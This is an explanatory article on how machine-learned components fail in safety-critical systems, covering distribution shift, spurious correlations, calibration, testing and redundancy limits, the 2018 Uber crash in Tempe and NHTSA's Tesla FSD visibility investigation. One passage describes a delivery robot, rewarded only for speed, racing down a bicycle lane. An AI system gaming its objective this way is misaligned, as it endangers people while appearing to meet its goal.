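# Failure modes of learned components in safety-critical systems

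## What a learned component is and how it can fail

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, car brakes, railway signals and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. For decades, engineers wrote the software in such systems by hand to meet written requirements. Many newer systems also contain learned components, parts whose behaviour engineers fit to data using machine learning. A typical example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. Other learned components interpret medical scans, steer drones or predict a cyclist's path.

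Engineers use learning for these jobs because nobody knows how to write the rules. In the most common method, supervised learning, people draw a box around each object in a large collection of images and label it. An algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, to reduce a "loss function", which measures how far the network's outputs are from the human labels. Engineers often train controllers with reinforcement learning instead, in which a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts itself to collect more reward.

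A learned component has a set of training examples in place of the written specification that an ordinary component has. The consequence for safety engineering is a central theme of the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report on the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. The specification for a brake controller might require full pressure within a set number of milliseconds after the driver presses the pedal, and engineers can test the code against that requirement. Sometimes they can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component meets a stated property for every input in a given range. No one can write a comparable requirement that defines "there is a car in this image" in terms of pixels.

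Training examples take the place of a written specification. They always specify the behavior incompletely, because no finite set of examples covers every possible camera image, let alone every combination of image and laser scan. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Learning algorithms do not guarantee this, and small changes to an image, including changes chosen by an attacker, can flip the output.

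Written requirements also have gaps, but an engineer can read a requirement and notice what it leaves out. Gaps in a training set are much harder to find. The National Academies point out that even "coverage" is hard to define for images, because every image is far from every other when they are compared pixel by pixel. Inspecting the trained network does not help much either, since nobody can yet identify gaps in its knowledge from its parameters.

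### The main failure modes

Some error is unavoidable when fitting a model to data. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and a network with zero loss on its training images can still get new ones wrong. Annotators miss objects or choose the wrong label, and an image of a distant figure in fog may not contain enough information for anyone to identify it. Engineers distinguish between uncertainty that comes from too little data and uncertainty that comes from noise or from things the sensor cannot register, such as an object around a corner. More training data reduces only the first kind.

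Learned components make errors on rare cases because training normally minimises the average loss, which rare cases barely affect. Suppose one image in a thousand shows a person in a wheelchair. A detector that misses every one of them loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and training may reduce the average loss more by slightly improving performance on parked cars. Testers can catch this by scoring the detector separately on wheelchair users, but only if someone has identified them as a group to test.

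Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a component learned from and the data it receives in use. Sometimes the training data leave out part of the operational domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, tasks) for which engineers designed the system. A sign detector trained on clear photographs of stop signs will be less reliable on the same signs in harsher conditions. A mismatch can also arise when developers use simulated data for situations too dangerous to stage, and the simulation differs from real roads. The mix of cases can change too. A network trained on scans from a university hospital may be used in a hospital that mostly treats military veterans, where medical conditions that were rare in training are common.

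The National Academies give two cases in which the shift looks minor to a person. Models trained on images from one make of MRI scanner lost accuracy on images from other machines. A drone controller trained by reinforcement learning beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. But after a small change to the track, human champions easily beat such controllers, although nothing in the drone had broken.

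A component can also get the right answer for a bad reason. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear, though they cite no source for the story. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining classifiers' outputs, describes a similar case in which researchers deliberately built a flawed classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier labelled an image "wolf" whenever it contained snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

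The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each image had driven the answer, three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

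A rigged classifier can show that trained people overlook such a flaw, but not how often the flaw arises by itself. Another result in *Why Should I Trust You?* is more informative about that. A text classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism scored 94.0 percent on test posts from the same collection, but only 57.3 percent, not far above guessing, on newly gathered web pages about the same subjects. The posts contained header lines and author names that revealed the correct label but were of no use on other text. When the researchers removed many of these clues, the test score fell to 88.6 percent and the score on the web pages rose to 69.0 percent. Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by the standard test would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. Test data from the same source as the training data contain the same accidental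 correlation, so testing on them cannot reveal it.

Public roads and hospitals are what engineers call open worlds, where systems encounter things that were not in their training data. Novelty detection tries to recognise inputs unlike anything in that data by comparing the network's internal representation of a new object with its representations of familiar ones. The National Academies identify a structural problem with this method, which is that a network learns only the features its training task requires. If size was enough to separate cars from trucks, the network may represent a loaded hay cart as it would a truck, and the detector would not flag it. Engineers can test a detector by leaving some known kinds of object out of the training data and checking whether it flags them. The result applies to deployment only if those objects are representative of the unfamiliar ones the system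 will meet, and nobody can test that in advance. The check on whether the system is still inside its operational domain has a similar weakness when it depends on a learned component, such as a fog detector.

A learned component has calibrated uncertainty when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and it is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than that. For example, if it gives a probability of 0.99 that a pedestrian is heading for one of several places, the pedestrian should go to one of them 99 percent of the time. The rest of the system acts on these probabilities. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach until it can, but if the component gives the object a wrong label with high confidence, the car has no reason to slow down. Calibration needs comparatively little data, but the data must resemble the conditions of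 use, so a change in conditions can both raise the error rate and make the stated confidence unreliable.

Learned controllers can also fail by becoming unstable, which means they amplify disturbances instead of damping them. A vehicle that has drifted left, for example, swings too far right, and then even further left. The National Academies warn that controllers from reinforcement learning, especially those built on neural networks, may become unstable and crash, but they cite no experiment, accident or failure rate. The drone race does not support the warning either, because it shows a loss of performance on an altered track, not a growing oscillation. The warning is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for distribution shift.

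### From a wrong output to an accident

A wrong output does not cause harm by itself. A hazard is a condition of the system in which a harmful accident can happen. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on engineering with machine learning, gives the example of a delivery robot going too fast on a sidewalk while not recognising pedestrians.

Suppose the robot's detector misses a woman in one image. If it detects her in the next image, a fraction of a second later, probably no harm results. If it keeps missing her, the speed controller receives a report that the path is clear and holds its speed, and the robot is now in the hazardous condition. Even then, an accident happens only if she is in the robot's way and neither of them stops or swerves in time. Designers can interrupt this sequence at several points by capping the speed, fitting a bumper switch that cuts the motor, or adding a runtime monitor,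 a separate component that checks the system during operation and triggers a fallback when a limit is about to be crossed.

This is why safety engineers separate reliability, which is how often a part does its job, from safety, which is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. *Safety* uses an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse, so a tank with thinner walls and a relief valve can be safer. Similarly, a more accurate pedestrian detector makes misses rarer but doesn't make any single miss less harmful. Accidents can also happen when every part works as specified but the parts interact in a way nobody foresaw.

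After an accident, it is often hard to tell whether the learned component was at fault. If a robot hits a pedestrian, it may have been going too fast because the detector missed the pedestrian, because another component misjudged the right speed for the pavement, because the speed controller had a bug or because the brakes failed. Several of these can be true at once. Investigators can check written code against its requirements and find the line that departs from them, but they can't do this for a detector because no requirement specifies its output for each image. The National Academies list the ability to trace an output error to the training data, or to a departure from the operational domain, among the qualities that still need research. An investigation may therefore establish that the robot failed to brake, but not which part failed or whether any part departed from its design.

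People often confuse accidents, misuse and unexpected behaviour when they discuss such events. An accident is an unplanned event that causes harm. Misuse is a person's use of a system outside its instructions. Engineers call it foreseeable misuse when a designer could have expected it, as with a driver who stops watching the road because the car steers itself. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, includes foreseeable misuse among the problems designers must address, along with situations that exceed what a correctly working system can handle. Deliberate interference differs from misuse because the person wants the system to fail and can search for an input that makes it do so. A low error rate in random testing gives little assurance against such a search.

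Unexpected behaviour is anything a system does that its designers did not anticipate, whether or not it hurts anyone. A delivery robot that developers have rewarded only for arriving quickly may race down a bicycle lane. This meets its stated objective, but the developers chose the wrong objective. The categories can overlap. For example, a driver may be reading messages when the car responds to a faded lane marking in a way its makers never saw in testing, and hits a barrier. The remedies, keeping the driver's attention on the road and finding the faded markings in advance, are still separate engineering tasks.

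### Ninety-seven percent and one in a billion

The National Academies compare two numbers to show how far learned components are from the standards of safety engineering. They report that the best image-recognition algorithm correctly classifies 97.0 percent of images on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs labelled by the object they show. A common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10^-9, or one in a billion. The gap is real, but the two numbers measure different things, and the 97.0 percent figure overstates how well the algorithm performs.

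The figure comes from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019). It is the "top-five" accuracy of the paper's largest network, meaning the share of images for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The first guess was right for 84.3 percent of images, so its error rate was 15.7 percent, about five times the 3 percent that a reader of the comparison would infer. Because the network dates from 2019, neither score measures what current networks can do. Elsewhere in their report, the National Academies make the same comparison with an error rate of 5 percent, which suggests that the exact figure matters little to their argument.

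ImageNet accuracy is measured per image. The report's summary gives the 10^-9 without a unit, but in aviation the unit is the flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a catastrophic "failure condition" as one that would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. Its average probability should be on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators looked at the accident record and set a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10^-7 per hour, from all of an aircraft's systems together. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill, which leaves 10^-9 for each.

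So the number is an allowance for one kind of failure in one aircraft. It is also a guideline. The FAA treats meeting it as some evidence that a design is safe, but not necessarily enough. Separately, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be.

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. At an error rate of 3 percent, 1,080 of the outputs would be wrong. A limit of one dangerous error per billion hours allows one in 36 trillion images. This rough comparison overstates the danger in one respect, because most wrong outputs are harmless. The benchmark counts a confusion between two breeds of dog as a full error, for example, but a car would treat both dogs alike. The comparison also understates the danger, because errors come in runs. Consecutive images show nearly the same scene, so a detector that misses a pedestrian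 once is likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next image. To convert errors per image into accidents per hour, engineers need to model everything between the camera and the brakes.

Road traffic today is also nowhere near the aviation figure. According to RAND, an American research organisation, 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 3 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, some 300 times the aviation allowance. The comparison is loose, because the road figure covers deaths from every cause and the aviation figure covers a single failure condition. Still, a self-driving car could be much safer than a human driver and remain far from 10^-9 per hour.

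The National Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap, and that designers must make the system meet the required rate using components that cannot meet it on their own. This conclusion holds whether the learned component's error rate is 3 percent or 15.7 percent, and it would still hold at 0.01 percent.

### The limits of testing and of backups

Manufacturers who skip the modelling and rely on driving alone need very many hours without a failure to show that the failure rate is low. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of driving n hours without one is e^(−λn). When λ is 3/n, this probability is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. A tester who has seen no failures in n hours can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is at most about 3/n.

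To support a claim of 10^-9 per hour, n has to be about 3 billion hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving day and night would need 114 years, or a million hours per car. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The same rule works in miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the trade site Engineering.com, reports a calculation by RAND researchers that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

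Learned components strain the assumptions behind the rule. The rule assumes a constant failure rate, which requires conditions in use to match those in the test, and under distribution shift they do not. It also assumes that the component stays the same, but the National Academies hold that a system in an open world must keep collecting novel cases and retraining on them. Each retraining changes the component somewhat, so the hours driven with the earlier version are only indirect evidence about the new one. Developers therefore combine test driving with simulation and with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

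Engineers traditionally use redundancy to build dependable systems from undependable parts. If two pedestrian detectors each miss 3 percent of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.09 percent of cases (0.03 × 0.03). Six such detectors would all miss the same pedestrian less than once in a billion cases.

But suppose the second detector also misses 30 percent of the pedestrians that the first one misses. Then both fail in 0.03 × 0.30 of cases, or 0.9 percent, which is ten times the rate expected if their failures were independent. The second detector therefore cuts the misses by a factor of a little more than 3, instead of 33. Further detectors may add even less. If low sun blinds every camera in one case out of 10,000, adding cameras cannot bring the joint failure rate below one in 10,000.

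In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several copies or backups fail together. The FAA expects safety analyses of any aircraft system to consider such failures. Learned components can also fail together because of their training data, since two networks trained on the same images have the same gaps, even if different teams designed them. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, help because glare and darkness affect them differently from a camera. Even then, engineers need to show that the detectors fail independently. They can estimate the overlap by running both detectors on the same labelled cases and counting the cases both miss, and the estimate holds for conditions like those in the test.

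## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An Uber employee, the "vehicle operator", sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

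The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame, obtained the car's recorded data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account. A supporting document, its *Vehicle Automation Report*, describes the software.

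### The last six seconds

The car had a lidar on its roof, eight radars and several cameras. The system combined their data to detect objects and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). It then predicted each object's path and changed the car's planned path if the two crossed.

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. She was walking from left to right, and the car was in the right-hand lane. The NTSB reconstructed what followed:

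| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
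| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency for the first time. It did not brake hard. The car had slowed slightly up to then because it was planning to turn right at the next intersection. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

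### Why the car did not foresee the crossing

The system predicted an object's path from a "goal" based on the object's label and from its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. The system normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's history and treated it as new. A new object has only one known position, which is not enough to calculate speed or direction, so the system usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. The system also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

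The changing labels therefore kept erasing the evidence that Herzberg was moving sideways. The table also shows a second problem, which many accounts of the crash leave out. The "bicycle" label lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, and the system had some history to work with for nearly all of that time, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. A steady label was evidently not enough to correct the prediction when the goal attached to that label was wrong.

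The system never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. That label might have helped, though the system was also weak at predicting when pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians near a crosswalk, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It could predict that they would cross only from their measured speed and direction, and only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

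If the system had predicted the crossing 2.5 seconds before impact, when it had just settled on "bicycle", it could still have stopped without treating the situation as an emergency. The system limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, and the braking could build up no faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop, and at that speed it covers 42 metres in a little over two seconds.

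### One second without braking

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than the system's normal limits allowed. In an emergency, the software began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it held back any planned braking. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator took over.

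The engineers added the delay because they worried about false alarms. A system still in development will sometimes detect a hazard that does not exist, and a car that brakes hard for no visible reason can cause a crash. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of those rear-end crashes followed unnecessary braking.

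If the danger remained after one second, the software checked whether its maximum permitted braking could still prevent the collision. The car braked if it could; otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact. The NTSB accepted that a short suppression could be technically reasonable, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk to the public.

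The operator got no warning when the suppression began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* describes the system as alerting her at that moment, but according to the recorded data, the alert came one second later. During that second, the car did nothing about the danger, and the design relied on her to notice it unaided.

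The one-second suppression of braking made less difference than it seems, on a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would still have hit Herzberg at somewhere between 30 and 35 mph, because the system limited how quickly braking could build up. Uber later raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With the higher limit and no suppression, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s mph. The suppression and the slow build-up of braking both mattered, but the system lost much more time in the four seconds when it had detected Herzberg and predicted no collision.

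### The two backups

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. These would have worked as a simple runtime monitor for Uber's software, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

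Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. When the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In most of these cases the car did not need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

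Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking worked. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. Together, the simulation and the test suggest that the factory system would probably have prevented the death, but 17 out of 20 is not the probability that it would have done so.

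The other backup was the operator. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

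The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. It attributed the operator's distraction to "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Makers of consumer cars with driver assistance also rely on the driver to step in when the system fails.

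Uber had made the problem worse in autumn 2017 by removing the second employee from each car. It had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom checked the video. Through the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

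### What was learned and what was written

The NTSB does not specify which parts of Uber's software were learned. It mentions machine learning only in general terms, as something that developers of automated driving depend on. The classifier that labeled objects from sensor data was very probably learned, as such classifiers usually are. If so, the learned component never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian and kept changing her classification.

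Most of the other faults look like ordinary design decisions that someone could have found in the code or its documentation. The software discarded an object's history when its label changed. It assumed that bicycles follow lanes, and it did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It waited a second before emergency braking. The system did what its designers had specified, and the car reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

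It is unclear why the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. In their descriptions of the crash data, both NTSB documents attribute this to the missing crosswalk, which would mean that a written rule or the map influenced the classification itself. But the analysis in the main report treats classification and the handling of mid-block crossings as separate limitations. On that account, the system could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to cross mid-block. This fits better with the description of the software, in which the system labels an object before assigning it a goal.

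Designers should expect the kind of errors the classifier made. A person walking beside a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and at a distance in the dark the sensor data may fit several labels. A sound design would keep track of where the object was going while its label was still uncertain.

### The NTSB's conclusions

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing causes were Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight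 of testing.

Most of the report's findings about the crash concern the organisation around the operator, although she is named first. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators regularly met people crossing mid-block. Their training covered such encounters, but the software did not allow for them.

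The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration require anyone testing automated vehicles on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that the agency evaluate each one. Submission was voluntary at the time, and 16 companies had filed an assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require developers to explain in their applications how they would deal with crashes and inattentive operators. Arizona was to have experts review the applications before it granted a permit. The NTSB asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

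### Uber's simulation of the same encounter

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the rules described above. The software kept an object's history when the object's label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. Uber removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash. It also moved its own radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. Each car again carried two employees, and a camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

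Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the impact, and predicted that she would cross. The car would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided her.

This shows that the sensors had collected enough information to prevent the crash, but not which software change made the difference. The new version contained changes besides those listed. It also labelled Herzberg correctly, so the result does not establish whether keeping her history would have been enough with the old, unstable labels. Uber ran the test itself after spending six months fixing the software, and success on one known case is little evidence of how the system would handle another unusual pedestrian. Uber did report that removing the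 suppression had caused no increase in false alarms, but only at speeds of up to 25 mph.

### Would a safety case have exposed the faults?

After the crash, UL, a US safety-testing and standards organisation, published UL 4600, which requires developers to make a safety case, an explicit argument that such a system is safe. It also gives long lists of prompts for them to consider. The first edition was UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020). The third and current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added self-driving trucks.

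The other document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers AI, mainly machine learning, in series-production road vehicles. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) more quickly than a full standard. It marked this one for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions and concepts, and Part 2 covers general requirements.

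A safety case would very probably have exposed that the car's software made no allowance for people crossing mid-block. Anyone arguing that the car was safe on city streets would have had to explain how it handled such pedestrians, and Uber's operators could have told an assessor how often they appeared. A safety case would very probably also have exposed the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable, because such a rule is hard to justify convincingly in writing.

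The discarding of tracking history is harder to catch because it was harmless until the labels became unstable. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the specification for a traffic sign detector. One requirement is that the detector find a stop sign in 95 percent of the images that contain one within 80 metres. Tracking happens elsewhere in the vehicle, outside the AI system that the example assesses.

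A pedestrian classifier that met a similar target at ten images a second would be wrong once every two seconds on average. In Uber's design, each isolated error would have erased the history twice, once when the label changed and again when it changed back. The classifier would have passed its own test while making the prediction useless. Hawkins requires developers to report known weaknesses to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, but this safeguard works only if that team asks how an unstable label affects the tracker. An assessor using UL 4600 is more likely to ask, because the standard covers the whole vehicle and has requirements on object tracking. Its second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised those requirements.

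Neither document adequately covers the operator. UL assumes that no human supervises the vehicle and excludes drivers' vigilance from the scope of UL 4600, but Uber's safety argument in 2018 depended almost entirely on that vigilance. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to other, vehicle-level standards, so the decision to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking would also have fallen outside it. While UL 4600 was still in draft, the NTSB noted that it was not expected to give comprehensive guidance for testing. A developer could still use its method for a test car, but would have to add the claim that the operator will watch the road, and find evidence for it. That claim mattered most in Tempe, and Uber's own camera footage would have been evidence against it.

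## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets as well as highways. Despite the name, the driver has to watch the road at all times and take over when the system makes a mistake. Tesla relies on its customers to do this, while Uber's test car in Tempe had a paid employee, who was looking at her phone before the crash.

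The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether FSD can recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. NHTSA has not said which components failed in the crashes it is examining, but FSD does contain learned components. In a letter urging NHTSA to examine Tesla's safety claims, Senator Markey's office (2026) describes workers who labelled road markings and other features in video from the cars, which is how developers prepare data for supervised learning.

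### From radar and cameras to cameras alone

Until mid-2021, Tesla's cars combined cameras with a forward-facing radar. The company then began relying on cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It also switched off the radar in older cars, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

Radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light, and glare from a low sun does not affect radar. But ordinary car radar has low resolution and can register a bridge or a metal plate in the road as an obstacle. When radar and camera data conflict, the software has to select which to use.

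In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued for removing radar. He wrote that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone would be safer. He conceded that adding high-resolution radar to cameras would be safer still, but said no such radar existed. Electrek, a trade outlet openly critical of Tesla, replies that such radars are now common. It also reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of the decision, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

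Musk's worry about false detections is reasonable, and Uber's engineers shared it. NHTSA spent four years investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It closed the inquiry on 2 July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). On the same day, it sent Tesla a long list of questions about the opposite error, failing to react to something that is there.

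### A detector that depends on the cameras it checks

When Tesla dropped radar, it added a "degradation detection system" through a software update. The system is supposed to recognise when conditions have impaired the cameras and alert the driver. A runtime monitor like this is only useful if it keeps working when the component it monitors fails. FSD perceives the road only through cameras, so the monitor has to detect impairment from the images those same cameras produce.

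Simple software can detect when mud covers the lens or the whole image turns white. Detecting poor visibility is much harder when the image still looks plausible. Thin dust removes contrast mainly from distant objects, so a grey car 100 metres ahead can fade into the background while nearby lane markings stay sharp. Low sun may overexpose only the part of the image that contains the car. Either image can look like an empty road. If the network that detects vehicles is also overconfident in such conditions, its output doesn't indicate a problem either. This is a common-cause failure, because the same glare or dust hides both the obstacle and the evidence that something is hidden.

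The detector is probably a learned component itself. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA asks about two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the size of the training, validation and test datasets and the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. If Tesla had few such examples, the detector would be weakest in the conditions it is meant to detect.

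Tesla also has to choose how sensitive the detector should be. Suppose glare or dust seriously impairs the cameras in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 95 percent of those minutes, and gives a false alarm in only 1 percent of the others, will still produce more than ten false alarms for every correct one. Drivers soon learn to ignore such a warning. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more real cases. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections or needless braking in poor visibility, and to describe any trade-offs.

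### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before it closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The number of cars covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a pair of short documents, reports nine crashes, including one in November 2023 that killed a person. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

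An alert just before impact is nearly useless because the driver has no time to stop. At 60 mph, a car travels about 27 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels about 91 metres before stopping. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in 3.4 seconds, so a warning about a stationary obstacle has to come at least 3.4 seconds before the car would hit it, and earlier if the driver is looking elsewhere.

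Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The analysis implies that the update would have made little difference in the other six. When NHTSA opened the second stage of its investigation, it raised concerns about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated". It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

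Tesla said in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has asked for the test results. Even if the technique works as described, it addresses glare but not fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is a small number, and NHTSA has not calculated a crash rate for poor visibility. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

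### NHTSA's questions about radar, warnings and marketing

One of the 24 requests in the July letter concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the company had submitted during the first stage. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and wants the emails, test records and technical reports behind it. Electrek expects the document to show that Tesla knew radar caught hazards that cameras miss, but bases this only on the title.

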